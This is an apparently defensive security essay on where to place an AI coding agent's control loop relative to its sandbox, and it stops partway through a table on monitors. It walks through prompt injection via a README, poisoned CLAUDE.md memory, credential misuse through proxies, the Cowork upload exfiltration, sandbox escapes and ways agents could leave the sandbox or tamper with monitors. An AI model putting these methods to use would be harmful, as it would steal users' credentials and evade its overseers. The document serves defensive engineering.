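Other products handle git credentials differently. E2B offers a function that stores them on the sandbox's disk, but it put the word "dangerously" in the function's name and warns that any process or agent in the sandbox can read them. LangChain by default gives its hosted agents the repository token in an environment variable, for use by git and GitHub's command-line program. It keeps the token out of the saved conversation, but commands in the sandbox can normally read such a variable. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (philschmid, 2026) describes a setup for agents hosted through Google's Gemini API in which the sandbox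 holds a dummy token and a proxy replaces it with the real one.

### Tampering with the loop

When the loop runs inside the sandbox, an attacker can also change the agent's later behavior by running commands that edit its program, settings, instructions and memory. An edit takes effect when the loop next reads what was changed. A program usually loads its code once, so an edit to the code takes effect at the next start. An edited history takes effect when the loop resumes the session, as it did in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

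Limits are vulnerable too if the loop enforces them itself. If the developer has set a maximum of 50 passes, a hostile command could raise the maximum in the settings file and restart the loop. The command could not change limits enforced outside the sandbox, such as the model provider's spending cap on the API key or the host's time limit on the container.

Edits to the loop's program and local settings are stored in the container, so they survive into the next run if the operator keeps it. They disappear if the operator deletes the container after each task and builds the next one from a clean image.

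Anthropic lists several kinds of material that are meant to outlast the container: product memory, mounted workspaces, the saved state of scheduled and long-running agents, and CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's standing instructions for Claude. If an injection gets into any of these, the agent loads it again each time it starts. Anthropic compares this to intruders leaving something on a computer so they can return, and expects that agents will increasingly need to scan such material at startup.

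In the running example, the hijacked agent could add a sentence to the project's CLAUDE.md file and upload it along with the fix. The sentence would stay in the repository after the developer deletes the container. The next agent would read it as part of the project's instructions, where it is likely to carry more weight than a comment in a README. A reviewer who looks only at the repaired test would miss it.

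Moving the loop outside does not prevent this. Managed Agents runs its loop outside the sandbox, yet it loads skills from a folder in the attached repository. It looks for them once per session, in the version it checks out at the start. A skill that a hijacked agent adds therefore cannot affect the current session, but it can affect any later session that starts from the changed branch.

Mendral keeps skills and memory in a shared database that commands in the sandbox cannot write to. Every change has to go through the harness, which could record and undo it, so tampering is easier to detect. But the model can still save a poisoned note with its ordinary writing tool, and Luzzardi explains that parallel sessions in the same organisation see a new note as soon as the agent writes it. In a separate container with its own memory files, the note would affect only later work in that container.

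Settings can be more dangerous than notes because some of them contain commands. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository whose settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. The failure was in the harness's startup code, which was outside the command sandbox. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing a project's settings.

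An outside attacker wrote the settings file in that case, but a hijacked agent that can write to a repository could leave a similar file for the next person who opens the repository. The consent prompt gives little protection if that person already trusts the project. Settings are safer where the agent cannot write to them. According to Anthropic, an organisation using Claude Code can set permission rules centrally and have the program ignore any in the repository. For instructions and skills that have to stay in the repository, the operator can require a person to review every change before another agent loads them.

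## Can the loop stay inside if credentials are kept outside?

The command in the poisoned README could steal so much from the shared container because the loop, git and the tests all kept their credentials there. An operator can fix this without moving the loop by running the whole agent in a strong sandbox that holds no real credentials. A proxy outside the sandbox then adds the real ones to outgoing requests.

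A sandbox around the whole agent also confines the hooks and built-in tools that a command sandbox leaves out. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, adds that a harness can inspect a command before starting it but can't control the other programs the command starts. It therefore recommends putting the entire development environment in a sandbox, preferably with its own kernel, and injecting secrets instead of sharing them with the agent.

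Anthropic describes another advantage of keeping the loop inside. In the first design of Claude Cowork, the loop ran inside a virtual machine, and no program on the host had the authority to let a command run outside it. Claude Code's loop, by contrast, decides for each command whether to use the command sandbox, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead it to run a command without that protection.

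### How Docker Sandboxes adds a credential

Docker Sandboxes runs an agent such as Claude Code in a micro-VM on the developer's computer. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent can gain root privileges inside the VM, and Docker relies on the hypervisor for isolation, not on separation between programs in the VM. The loop and the commands it runs therefore have to be treated as a single untrusted unit.

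Suppose the developer has stored the model key in the laptop's keychain and the loop wants to call the model. Docker's *Architecture* divides the request into six steps:

1. The loop prepares the request with a sentinel, a stand-in value, where the key should be.
2. The request leaves the virtual machine and reaches a proxy on the laptop.
3. The proxy checks the destination against the network policy and continues only if a rule permits it.
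4. The proxy looks up the matching credential on the laptop.
5. The proxy replaces the sentinel in the request's header with the real key and forwards the request.
6. The model provider's response returns through the proxy to the loop.

In step 5, the proxy must change an encrypted request, so it decrypts the traffic and re-encrypts it using a certificate authority that the sandbox trusts, as Docker explains. The proxy can therefore read whatever the agent sends this way, and a flaw in the proxy could expose both the credentials and the traffic.

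According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy adds credentials only to encrypted web requests. The tests probably don't connect to the database through web requests, so the database password would still have to be inside the virtual machine, as it would with the vault in Managed Agents.

A service might also send a secret back, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy searches the response for secrets that developers define themselves and masks any copy it recognises. Docker warns that this can miss a secret the service has altered, such as by splitting it across several fields.

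The project folder can bring more secrets into the sandbox. Developers often keep passwords in a file called `.env`, which they tell git to ignore. In Docker's clone mode, the agent edits a private copy of the repository and cannot change the original, but the virtual machine can still read the original folder, including the files that git ignores. If the database password is in `.env`, a hostile command can read it even if the proxy works perfectly.

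### Tools that still run on the host

Docker also provides an MCP gateway, which runs on the laptop and connects the agent to its MCP servers. According to Docker's *MCP gateway* documentation, remote servers run on other companies' machines. Local servers that the gateway starts run on the laptop, outside the virtual machine, where they may have access to the developer's files, network and credentials. If one of these local servers starts a container, it uses the laptop's Docker installation. Docker tells developers to use only commands and images they trust.

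This is partly deliberate. Docker's *Highlights from AWS re:Invent* argues that an agent should have only the credential for its model, and that all others belong to the tools around it. A developer could follow this advice by giving the agent a local tool that looks up records in the database. The agent could then inspect a table without holding the password, but the tool would have to refuse harmful queries, because the virtual machine does not confine the tool. The tests would still need their own connection.

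An organisation can have the gateway check each tool call against its policies, and commands in the virtual machine cannot alter that check. But unless the developer names a fixed set of servers when creating the sandbox, the agent can search all the servers registered on the laptop and attach them itself. An agent hijacked while fixing a test might then find a tool that the developer registered for a different project.

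### Why Browser Use moved its loop inside

Browser Use, a company that runs agents that operate web browsers, moved its loop into the sandbox, against the trend that Rivet described. *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) explains that the loop used to run on the company's backend and send code to a separate sandbox. Cundric considered this secure, but the loop shared a process with the customer-facing API. Each new release of the backend killed every running agent, and an agent that used too much memory slowed the API.

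Browser Use could have solved both problems by giving the loop its own server, so neither is in itself a reason to run the loop next to the commands. Cundric, whose rule is that an agent should have "nothing worth stealing and nothing worth preserving", also wanted agents that the company could kill, restart and replace at will.

In the 2026 redesign, each agent got its own micro-VM, which received a session token, a session identifier and the address of a control plane, a service outside the VM that held the real credentials. On every request, the control plane checked that the session was still active, then carried out the operation itself. To save a file, the agent requested a web address from the control plane that allowed an upload for that session only, so the storage key never entered the VM.

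The control plane also kept the conversation history in its database. For each model call, the loop sent only the new messages, and the control plane added them to the history before calling the model. A hostile command could presumably have added false messages, but could not have rewritten old ones. The control plane enforced the spending limit too, so changing a setting in the virtual machine would not have raised it.

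Browser Use took further precautions inside the virtual machine. The loop's program started as root, then gave up its privileges before the agent ran any code. It also deleted the token from its environment variables after reading it. Cundric says the token was useless outside the company's private network, which matters more because the loop still had to keep the token in memory.

About six months later, Browser Use moved the virtual machines to an Amazon service. Cundric's *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore* presents the security design as unchanged, but two details weaken it. The agent now keeps its state in a database file in its workspace, with the control plane as a backup. If that file includes the conversation, a hostile command may be able to rewrite it. The network rules also allow connections to public websites over HTTPS, which the agent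 needs to reach its browser and transfer files. A hijacked agent could use one to send out a customer's documents, even though it has no credentials to steal.

### Using a credential without reading it

Suppose the agent with the failing test runs in Docker Sandboxes, with the model key and a GitHub token in the laptop's keychain. The command from the README searches the virtual machine and finds stand-ins for the key and token, along with the database password. The stand-ins are useless to the attacker, and the network policy blocks connections to the outside address unless a rule allows them.

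A different instruction could do much more damage. Docker's proxy chooses a credential by the destination of the request, so it adds the GitHub token to a hostile command's request just as it does to git's. The proxy then acts as a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its authority for a caller that has less. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, from the hosting company Vercel, acknowledges that a proxy stops an attacker from copying secrets out, but not from misusing them while the system is running.

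The damage the command can do depends on what the token permits. Docker suggests supplying the token from the developer's own GitHub command-line program, and that token may give access to many repositories. By default, every sandbox on the laptop can use the token, and the proxy adds it to requests for several GitHub domains, including the one where users share snippets of text. A hijacked agent could therefore read private code from an unrelated project and publish it without seeing the token.

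SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign their code, work similarly. The private key stays on the laptop, but by default Docker lets any process in the virtual machine request signatures made with it. A hostile command could sign a malicious change in the developer's name, and the signature would remain valid after the developer deleted the sandbox.

Keeping a credential unreadable still limits the attacker considerably. Unlike with a copied token, the attacker can use the credential only through the proxy, which can record or refuse each request, and loses access when the sandbox stops. But stopping the sandbox does not retract code that the agent has already published.

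Operators can limit misuse further by tying credentials to a session. Browser Use's control plane rejects a token once its session has ended. A Docker user can restrict a secret to one sandbox and remove it while the sandbox is running. These measures stop one task from using another's access, but a hijacked agent can still misuse the access its current session has.

Narrow permissions reduce the damage within the session. In the example, a token limited to the repository with the failing test would have kept the unrelated project private. *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a guide from the software vendor Aident, describes GitLost, a demonstration that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on repositories automatically. The agent in the demonstration could read private repositories and post public comments, and text in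 a public issue led it to post private content in a public comment.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a service designed to keep secrets away from agents. The agent's container has no secrets, and a separate proxy holds the model key. GitHub concedes a trade-off, because coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and the repository to be useful.

The service also limits what an agent can write. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agent can only read by default, and any change has to go through a "safe output" such as a pull request or a comment. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) explains that the agent declares the operation it wants, and a separate component with write permission applies the operator's constraints. If the agent with the failing test worked this way, it could propose a harmful change, but a reviewer could reject the change before it reached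 the main code.

Checking the type of operation cannot by itself protect confidential text. The agent may be allowed to post public comments, and the component that posts them would have to detect that the words came from a private repository. Denying the agent access to private repositories while it handles text from the public is more reliable.

### The upload that left Claude Cowork

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox does not help when attackers supply their own. PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated this with Claude Cowork two days after Anthropic released it as a research preview (linked in Willison, January 14, 2026). According to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the attack used a known flaw in Claude's code execution environment that Anthropic had not fixed.

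This was the Cowork failure described earlier. The file with the hidden instructions also contained the attacker's Anthropic API key, and Claude used that key for the upload. The user's credentials never left the computer's keychain.

An allowlist entry permits every function available at that address, and Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to treat each entry simply as a safe destination. When it allowed its own domain so that Cowork could call the model, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

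Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy, this one inside the virtual machine, to intercept traffic to the Anthropic API. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make a server fetch data on the agent's behalf.

Anthropic put the check there because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's, so a request with the attacker's own valid key looks normal. According to Anthropic, only the virtual machine can identify where the request came from.

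That is a good reason not to rely on the servers, but it does not rule out a proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine. Such a proxy could also identify the source of the traffic if all of it had to pass through there, as in Docker Sandboxes. Docker's proxy might have stopped this upload without a special rule, because it overwrites the key in requests to services whose credentials it manages. The files would then probably have gone to the user's own account.

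That protection would not extend to permitted domains for which the developer has stored no credential, because Docker's proxy would have nothing to replace the attacker's key with. Docker warns that its default allowlist includes broad entries, such as one covering many Google services besides AI, and advises users to remove any they don't need.

The check inside Cowork's virtual machine would probably fail if an agent gained root there. Anthropic writes that two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms would still work in that case, because something outside the machine's kernel enforces them. The other four depend on that kernel. Anthropic does not say which group the new proxy belongs to, but a program inside the machine would normally depend on the kernel, so an agent with root could stop it or send traffic around it. The original gap would then reopen if the outer controls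 still allowed connections to Anthropic's domain.

The fix is still worthwhile, since the disclosed attack didn't need root. In Cowork's original design, Claude ran as an ordinary user, so an attacker would now have to gain root as well as mislead the model. The same check would be much weaker in Docker Sandboxes, where the agent can become root at any time.

An operator can avoid the problem by giving the agent a narrower service than the provider's whole API. The control plane in Browser Use's first design, for example, accepted new messages and called the model itself. If such a service offers no way to upload files to a model provider, and the network blocks direct connections to one, an attacker's key is useless inside the virtual machine.

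### What still needs protection outside

A loop inside the sandbox can therefore be about as safe from credential theft as one outside, if the proxy can add the credentials it needs. Commands that an outside loop sends to the sandbox need the same protection. Anthropic notes that Managed Agents customers who run their sandboxes on Vercel can have Vercel's firewall add credentials at the network boundary.

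The proxy helps less with shared network access, because every command can still use the loop's route to the model. A narrow control plane makes that route harder to abuse, while running the loop outside the sandbox lets the operator remove the route from it.

The proxy also doesn't protect the loop. In Docker Sandboxes, a hostile command can still tamper with the agent's history, program and approval check. Browser Use's first design protected the history and the spending limit by moving them to the control plane, which took over part of the harness's work.

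Approvals must also be enforced outside the sandbox. A developer who wants to approve every upload to the repository needs the proxy, the MCP gateway or GitHub to enforce that rule, because a hijacked agent could skip a prompt shown by a loop inside the sandbox.

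## What new risks come with running the loop outside the sandbox?

Hostile commands cannot rewrite an approval check that runs outside the sandbox, but the loop that performs the check has powers the sandbox lacks. On a laptop, it can usually open any of the developer's files and start any program. The loop still takes requests from a model that reads the poisoned README, so an attacker who cannot escape the sandbox may be able to make the loop act for them.

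### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could tell Tymshare's compiler which file to write debugging output to. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

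Nobody had broken the protection system. Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the output, because it had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. He also found problems with the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. A list of forbidden files would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file.

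Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sets of permissions, the customer's and its own, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for those records to pass to the compiler.

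A loop outside the sandbox is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the developer's authority over the laptop, and each tool call gives it a name, such as a file path or a web address. The name does not show whether the request came from the developer's instructions or from the comment in the README.

The agent's case is harder in one respect, because a model's request may combine the developer's wishes with a stranger's text. The operating system could identify the customer using the compiler and check what that customer was allowed to do, but the loop cannot safely give a mixed request all the developer's rights. If the loop passes the request into the sandbox, the request gets only the sandbox's rights. The danger arises when the loop uses its own rights to act on the request.

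### Permission to leave the sandbox

Claude Code's command sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Even then, the process outside can let a command run without it. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can request a retry outside by setting a parameter in the tool call. Anthropic provides this option because some tools do not work inside. In an interactive session, the response depends mainly on the permission mode:

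| Permission mode | Response to a request to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual or accept edits | Claude Code asks the developer |
| Auto | A second model reviews the command |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Claude Code runs the command without asking |

A rule that approves a command in advance also approves its retry outside the sandbox, so the developer may never see an approval prompt. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an earlier version of the same guide, said that retries required the user's approval.

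Rules like this are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 48% of active command-line users in June had a rule that allowed either any shell command or any program run by an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent. A developer with such a rule who turns on the sandbox in manual mode has pre-approved many requests to leave it.

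Ordinary work can also require exceptions. Claude Code's sandbox sends network traffic through a proxy, which most database drivers ignore. The failing test therefore probably cannot connect to its database from inside the sandbox, even if the developer allows the address. Anthropic suggests listing such a command as one that runs outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access. It warns that if the command runs a script in the project folder, Claude can edit that script and then run it outside the sandbox. On Linux, it would be safer for the test script to start its own temporary database, since a sandboxed command can reach servers it started itself.

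People are poor at judging these requests. The approval rate of about 93% mentioned earlier was for Claude Code's permission prompts in general, and Anthropic's newer figure is 97%. The sandbox was meant to reduce prompts, and Anthropic reports that it removed 84% of them. People might pay more attention to the remaining prompts, but Anthropic has not published evidence that they do.

In auto mode, a model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this reviewer missed 17% of overeager actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The test used only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined,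 the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

Anthropic later compared the reviewer with people. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the size of the gap suggests that routine human approval adds little protection. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans.

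The reviewer helps against the confused deputy problem because it receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not the files Claude has read or Claude's explanations. The comment in the README therefore cannot reach it directly. Anthropic acknowledges that this also means the reviewer cannot always tell whether Claude looked up a detail or invented it.

Even so, an 11% miss rate is too high for a security boundary, particularly if a hijacked agent can try several approaches. Claude Code limits repeated attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but the person reviewing the prompts may approve them out of habit.

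An operator who needs a firm boundary should remove the loop's power to grant exceptions. In Claude Code's strict sandbox mode, the process outside the sandbox ignores requests to retry a command without it. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but a separate setting makes the program exit instead. Organisations can enforce both settings, but developers can still add their own commands to the list that runs outside the sandbox.

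In most modes, Claude Code passes the model's request to a person, a rule or a reviewer. But the security company Miggo describes a 2026 vulnerability in another agent, OpenClaude, whose default settings let the model turn off the sandbox for its own commands.

### Tools that the loop runs itself

Claude Code's built-in file and web tools run outside the command sandbox, under the harness's own permission rules. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, they do not run arbitrary code, so they are much less powerful than a shell. But a tool that can read any of the developer's files can still give a hijacked model credentials that sandboxed commands cannot read.

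The developer therefore has to protect a credential file from both the commands and the tools. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for an open-source project that uses Claude Code, calls the two protections "complementary, not redundant" and configures both. Claude Code makes this easier by adding its file permission rules to the sandbox's settings, so a rule against reading a file restricts both the reading tool and sandboxed commands.

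Permission rules work less well when they forbid particular shell commands, because Claude Code compares a rule with the text of the command, and the same action can be written in many ways. Apache Magpie treats such rules as advisory and relies on the sandbox's network allowlist for enforcement. But the allowlist doesn't apply to commands that run outside the sandbox, so the project requires confirmation before any that would change something other people can see.

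MCP servers on the laptop can do more damage than the built-in tools, because each is a separate program with the developer's full access. If one offers a tool that runs commands, the model can use it to run them outside the sandbox. Apache Magpie also warns that servers configured for a user's whole account are available in every project, along with their credentials. It recommends reviewing these servers regularly and removing any that the developer does not use.

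A remote MCP server cannot open files on the laptop by itself, but its operator can change what it does after the developer has approved it. With a local server, the developer can read the code and keep using the same version. Anthropic advises trying servers from outside its reviewed directory on invented data first, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm.

Unless the developer confines the whole agent, each of these tools needs its own limits.

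### Files that outside programs load later

Commands that a sandbox allows to write only to the project folder can still affect the rest of the laptop. Code editors, git and the harness all read settings from that folder, and some settings make them run a program. The agent can therefore cause code to run outside its sandbox without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) disclosed seven boundary failures in four products in July 2026. In most of them, trusted software outside the sandbox acted on what the agent had written. The vendors fixed five. Google downgraded the other two, which were in its Antigravity editor, and, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, did not patch them.

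The most direct defence is to stop the agent from writing such files. In Claude Code, the sandbox blocks commands from changing the agent's settings, skills and hooks, the project's list of MCP servers, and certain git, editor and shell files, even if they are in folders where commands can otherwise write. Developers can't exempt individual files, so they can remove this protection only by turning off all of the sandbox's file restrictions.

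This works only for files that Anthropic knows to be dangerous. A new editor extension might run a program named in a file that is not on the list. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a policy that denies everything by default and, where possible, running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. The second measure would help even with an unknown settings file, because any program the file started would still be sandboxed.

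Security researchers disagree about whether a person should be able to approve changes to these files. Cohen and colleagues call for explicit approval when an agent creates or changes something that runs automatically on the host. NVIDIA would not let a user approve the agent's change, and requires the user to edit the file by hand. NVIDIA's rule is safer because people readily approve prompts, but a developer who wants help with a hook has to copy the agent's suggestion into the file.

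Strict protection can also interfere with ordinary work. If a git merge needs to replace a protected file, it fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Claude may offer to run it again outside. A developer who agrees gives the whole git command full access just to change one file. Anthropic also suggests running the merge in a separate terminal, which at least keeps the agent from choosing the command.

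The same problem can arise when the whole agent runs inside a sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime confines the entire Claude Code process, which still needs to write to its own configuration folder. Anthropic warns that a session could leave hooks or MCP servers there that run without a sandbox the next time the developer starts Claude Code normally. The runtime automatically blocks some of the most dangerous files, but the developer has to block the others. On Linux, the runtime lists protected files at launch, so it may miss files in a repository the agent downloads later. Anthropic therefore recommends reviewing the writable folders after unattended work.

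A remote sandbox usually shares no folder with the developer's laptop, so the laptop's editor does not automatically read what the agent writes. The risk returns when the developer downloads the finished work and opens it in an editor, which may run commands from the project's settings and scripts. A reviewer should therefore check for changes to those files, as well as to the code, before opening the project.

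#### Settings that load before the user agrees

The three startup flaws in Claude Code described earlier were dangerous because the harness acted on a project's files before the user agreed to trust the folder. The Cloud Security Alliance lists a vulnerability of this kind, CVE-2025-59536, with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. Anthropic advises builders to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet. It gives the same advice for programs that listen for connections on the local machine.

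Snowflake, a data company, says in *Security* that its desktop agent replaces the chat with a request to trust the project folder. Until the user agrees, the program disables hooks, MCP servers, skills, instruction files and access to the project's files.

A trusted folder can still change, so Claude Code also limits what a project's settings can do after the user has trusted the folder. They can add restrictions on credentials, for example, but cannot turn off the sandbox's file restrictions or set where its proxy sends real credentials. If an organisation requires the sandbox, Claude Code also ignores other project settings that would loosen it. Other builders could likewise let a repository tighten the security policy but never relax it.

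### Claude Cowork's two designs

Anthropic has tried both placements in Claude Cowork. Cowork's users are less likely than programmers to understand shell commands, so Anthropic did not want to rely on them to approve commands. In the first design, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine, and no process outside it could exempt a command from the sandbox. The agent could access only the folder the user had selected and a folder with Claude's settings.

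When the loop ran inside the virtual machine, it could not start if the virtual machine failed to start, so Cowork could not tell the user what was wrong. Anthropic moved the loop to the host so that Claude could still respond and help with the problem, and left code execution in the virtual machine. Anthropic writes that the change had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the agent's code can use.

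This reason applies only to the code. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists several other functions that run on the host in local sessions. In a separate change, Anthropic had also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, because they were hard to audit there and could break when it was updated. Some also needed to connect to programs on the user's computer.

| Function | First design | Later local design | Main limit in the later design |
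|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and code | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | The virtual machine's boundary |
| Agent loop | Virtual machine | Host | The application's own rules |
| File reading and writing | Virtual machine | Host | The application's check of connected folders |
| Web fetching | Virtual machine | Host | The application's check of network settings |
| Local MCP servers | Virtual machine | Host | The user's or administrator's choice of servers |

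Anthropic describes the first design as running the whole agent in the virtual machine, which implies that the file and web tools ran there with the loop. The table is based on that assumption.

Anthropic's claim seems well founded for shell commands. The host loop also does not appear to have a way to run them outside the virtual machine. If the machine cannot start, the file and web tools continue to work, but shell commands fail with a message that the workspace is unavailable. Claude Code, by contrast, runs commands without a sandbox by default if its sandbox cannot start.

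The file tools have less protection in the later design. An error in the application's path check could now expose any file the application can open, whereas in the first design it could not expose the user's other documents because the virtual machine had no access to them. The check on connected folders is presumably Anthropic's own software, like the proxy that failed in Cowork.

Moving the loop outside the sandbox changed local MCP servers the most. A server that once ran in the virtual machine now has the access of an ordinary program on the user's computer, and a hijacked model can use that access through the server. Administrators can disable these servers on managed devices. Calling the added risk "minimal" may be fair for a user with no local servers, if the file and web checks work correctly, but it is too optimistic for a user with a powerful server.

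Computer use also runs outside the virtual machine, though moving the loop did not cause this. It lets Claude control the mouse and keyboard, so it has to act on the user's real desktop wherever the loop runs. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* stresses that computer use runs on the host, and Anthropic warns that computer use does not go through the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools.

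The migration took time. According to an earlier Anthropic guide, *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, organisations that had joined during the research preview were still on the older design while others used the host loop.

Anthropic has since put the loop and the code together again for most new work. Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, and each session has a temporary sandbox that contains both. Connector tokens stay outside the sandbox, and its network traffic is controlled by a proxy that it cannot change. This is close to the arrangement that keeps the loop inside the sandbox and the credentials outside. Anthropic keeps the local design for existing desktop installations.

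In the cloud version, the desktop app could still become a confused deputy, because Claude sends it requests for files on the user's computer, which the cloud sandbox can't access itself. The app limits file access to folders the user has connected, and Anthropic says each local tool call is checked against the user's permissions. The app does less than it would if it ran the entire loop, so the user's computer has less software that a hostile request could misuse.

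### Rules for an outside loop

A file tool on the host should resolve any symbolic links in a path, which are entries that point to another location, before checking whether the path is permitted. Anthropic warns that if the check comes first, a link inside a permitted folder can lead to a file outside it. When the sandbox and the host share a folder, a command in the sandbox could create such a link and the host tool could follow it.

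A single check may not be enough, because a command could change the link after the check but before the tool opens the file. The tool can avoid this by keeping an open handle to the permitted folder and having the operating system reject any path that leads out of it. The handle works much like Hardy's capability, because it identifies the folder and limits what the tool can open.

The loop should also treat everything the sandbox returns as untrusted, including file names, error messages and test results. It should limit the size of each result and never insert the text into a command that runs on the host. A hostile command controls its own output, so it can fake a passing test result. If the result matters, the operator can run the tests again in a clean sandbox.

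Results from trusted tools need the same care. A reliable GitHub connector can return a README that contains an attacker's instructions, so Anthropic recommends inspecting results from tools with network access as strictly as web pages, and before the model reads them. Afterwards, the log may contain only a successful call that the agent had permission to make. Anthropic also warns against trusting a report more because it comes from another of the operator's agents. If that agent has read the README, its report may include the attacker's instructions.

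Finally, the loop should have no general ability to run commands on its host. It should send every shell command to the sandbox and reject it if the sandbox is unavailable. Running the loop under a separate account, with access only to the files it needs, would also limit the damage from a mistake in its checks. Ziv Karliner, the chief executive of Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that an agent should never be able to grant itself authority for an action just because the action would help it finish a task. His company sells security products for agents, but the principle also follows from Hardy's case.

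For the agent with the failing test, the loop only has to call the model, pass commands to the sandbox, read and edit files in one project, and upload a proposed fix to one repository. The builder can write a separate check for each operation, and none requires the loop to start a model-chosen program on the developer's laptop.

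## What can a monitor see from each side?

Narrow permissions cannot prevent every harmful action, so an operator also needs a way to detect those that occur. A monitor is a program that records what an agent does and may raise an alarm. It misses attacks if it can observe too little of the agent's activity, and if the agent's commands can alter it, an attacker may make it report a normal run.

It is hard to give a monitor both a good view of a system and protection from tampering. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes this trade-off for intrusion detectors. A detector on the watched computer can inspect its files and programs, but an intruder who takes over the computer can blind the detector or make it report false data. A detector elsewhere on the network is much harder to attack, but it sees only the computer's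 traffic, so an intruder can hide from it more easily.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum tried to combine the advantages of monitoring from inside and outside by running the watched computer as a virtual machine and keeping the detector outside it. The hypervisor could read all of the machine's memory and processor state, while an intruder inside could not reach the detector. They assumed that hypervisors are hard to compromise because they are simple, and cited research hypervisors of about 30,000 lines of code. They also advised treating everything the detector reads from the virtual machine as possibly hostile, since malformed data could exploit a flaw in the detector.

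A loop that shares a sandbox with its commands is like the detector on the watched computer. It has access to the model's requests and the whole conversation, but a hostile command can change what it records. A network proxy outside the sandbox resembles the detector on the network.

### The semantic gap

A hypervisor works with memory pages and processor registers, whereas security rules are usually about files and programs. To list the programs running in a virtual machine, an outside detector needs the location and format of the process list in that version of the operating system. Jain, Baig and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2014 survey of the field, call this difference the semantic gap. Garfinkel and Rosenblum bridged it with a software library matched to the operating system inside the virtual machine.

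This solution again requires some trust in the watched system, which the outside detector was meant to avoid. The library works only if the watched system arranges its memory as expected, and an intruder who controls that system's kernel can keep a program off the list. Jain and colleagues found that every existing solution assumed the watched system was benign. Many tools also searched memory only at intervals, so they could miss a program that started and finished between searches.

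Garfinkel and Rosenblum's "lie detector" compared the list of processes found in the machine's memory with the list that ordinary programs inside the machine reported. A mismatch suggested that someone had tampered with the machine, whichever part they had changed.

A monitor of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, sees what an agent's programs do but not what the agent is trying to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. A monitor in the control loop has access to the instructions behind the script but does not observe what the script does when it runs.

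### One test command from three places

Suppose the hijacked agent has edited the project's test script to also read the database password from a file and send it to an outside address. The model then requests the usual test command, and the tests pass.

The loop records the command and its output, which contains the test results but nothing about the password. The earlier conversation is more useful because it includes the README's hidden comment and the edit to the test script. An investigator who reads back far enough could work out what happened.

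The sandbox's operating system can record each program that the script starts, each file it opens and each connection it attempts. The record would show that the script opened the password file and tried to connect to the outside address, but not why. The tests need the password, so opening the file would look normal. If the password were in an environment variable, there might be no event to record, because a program can read its own variables from memory without a system call.

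A network proxy outside the sandbox records the attempted connection and whether the policy allowed it. If the proxy decrypts traffic, it can also record what the script sent. It can't see which files the script read, and it may not be able to identify which program made the request.

| Where the monitor is | What it can record | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
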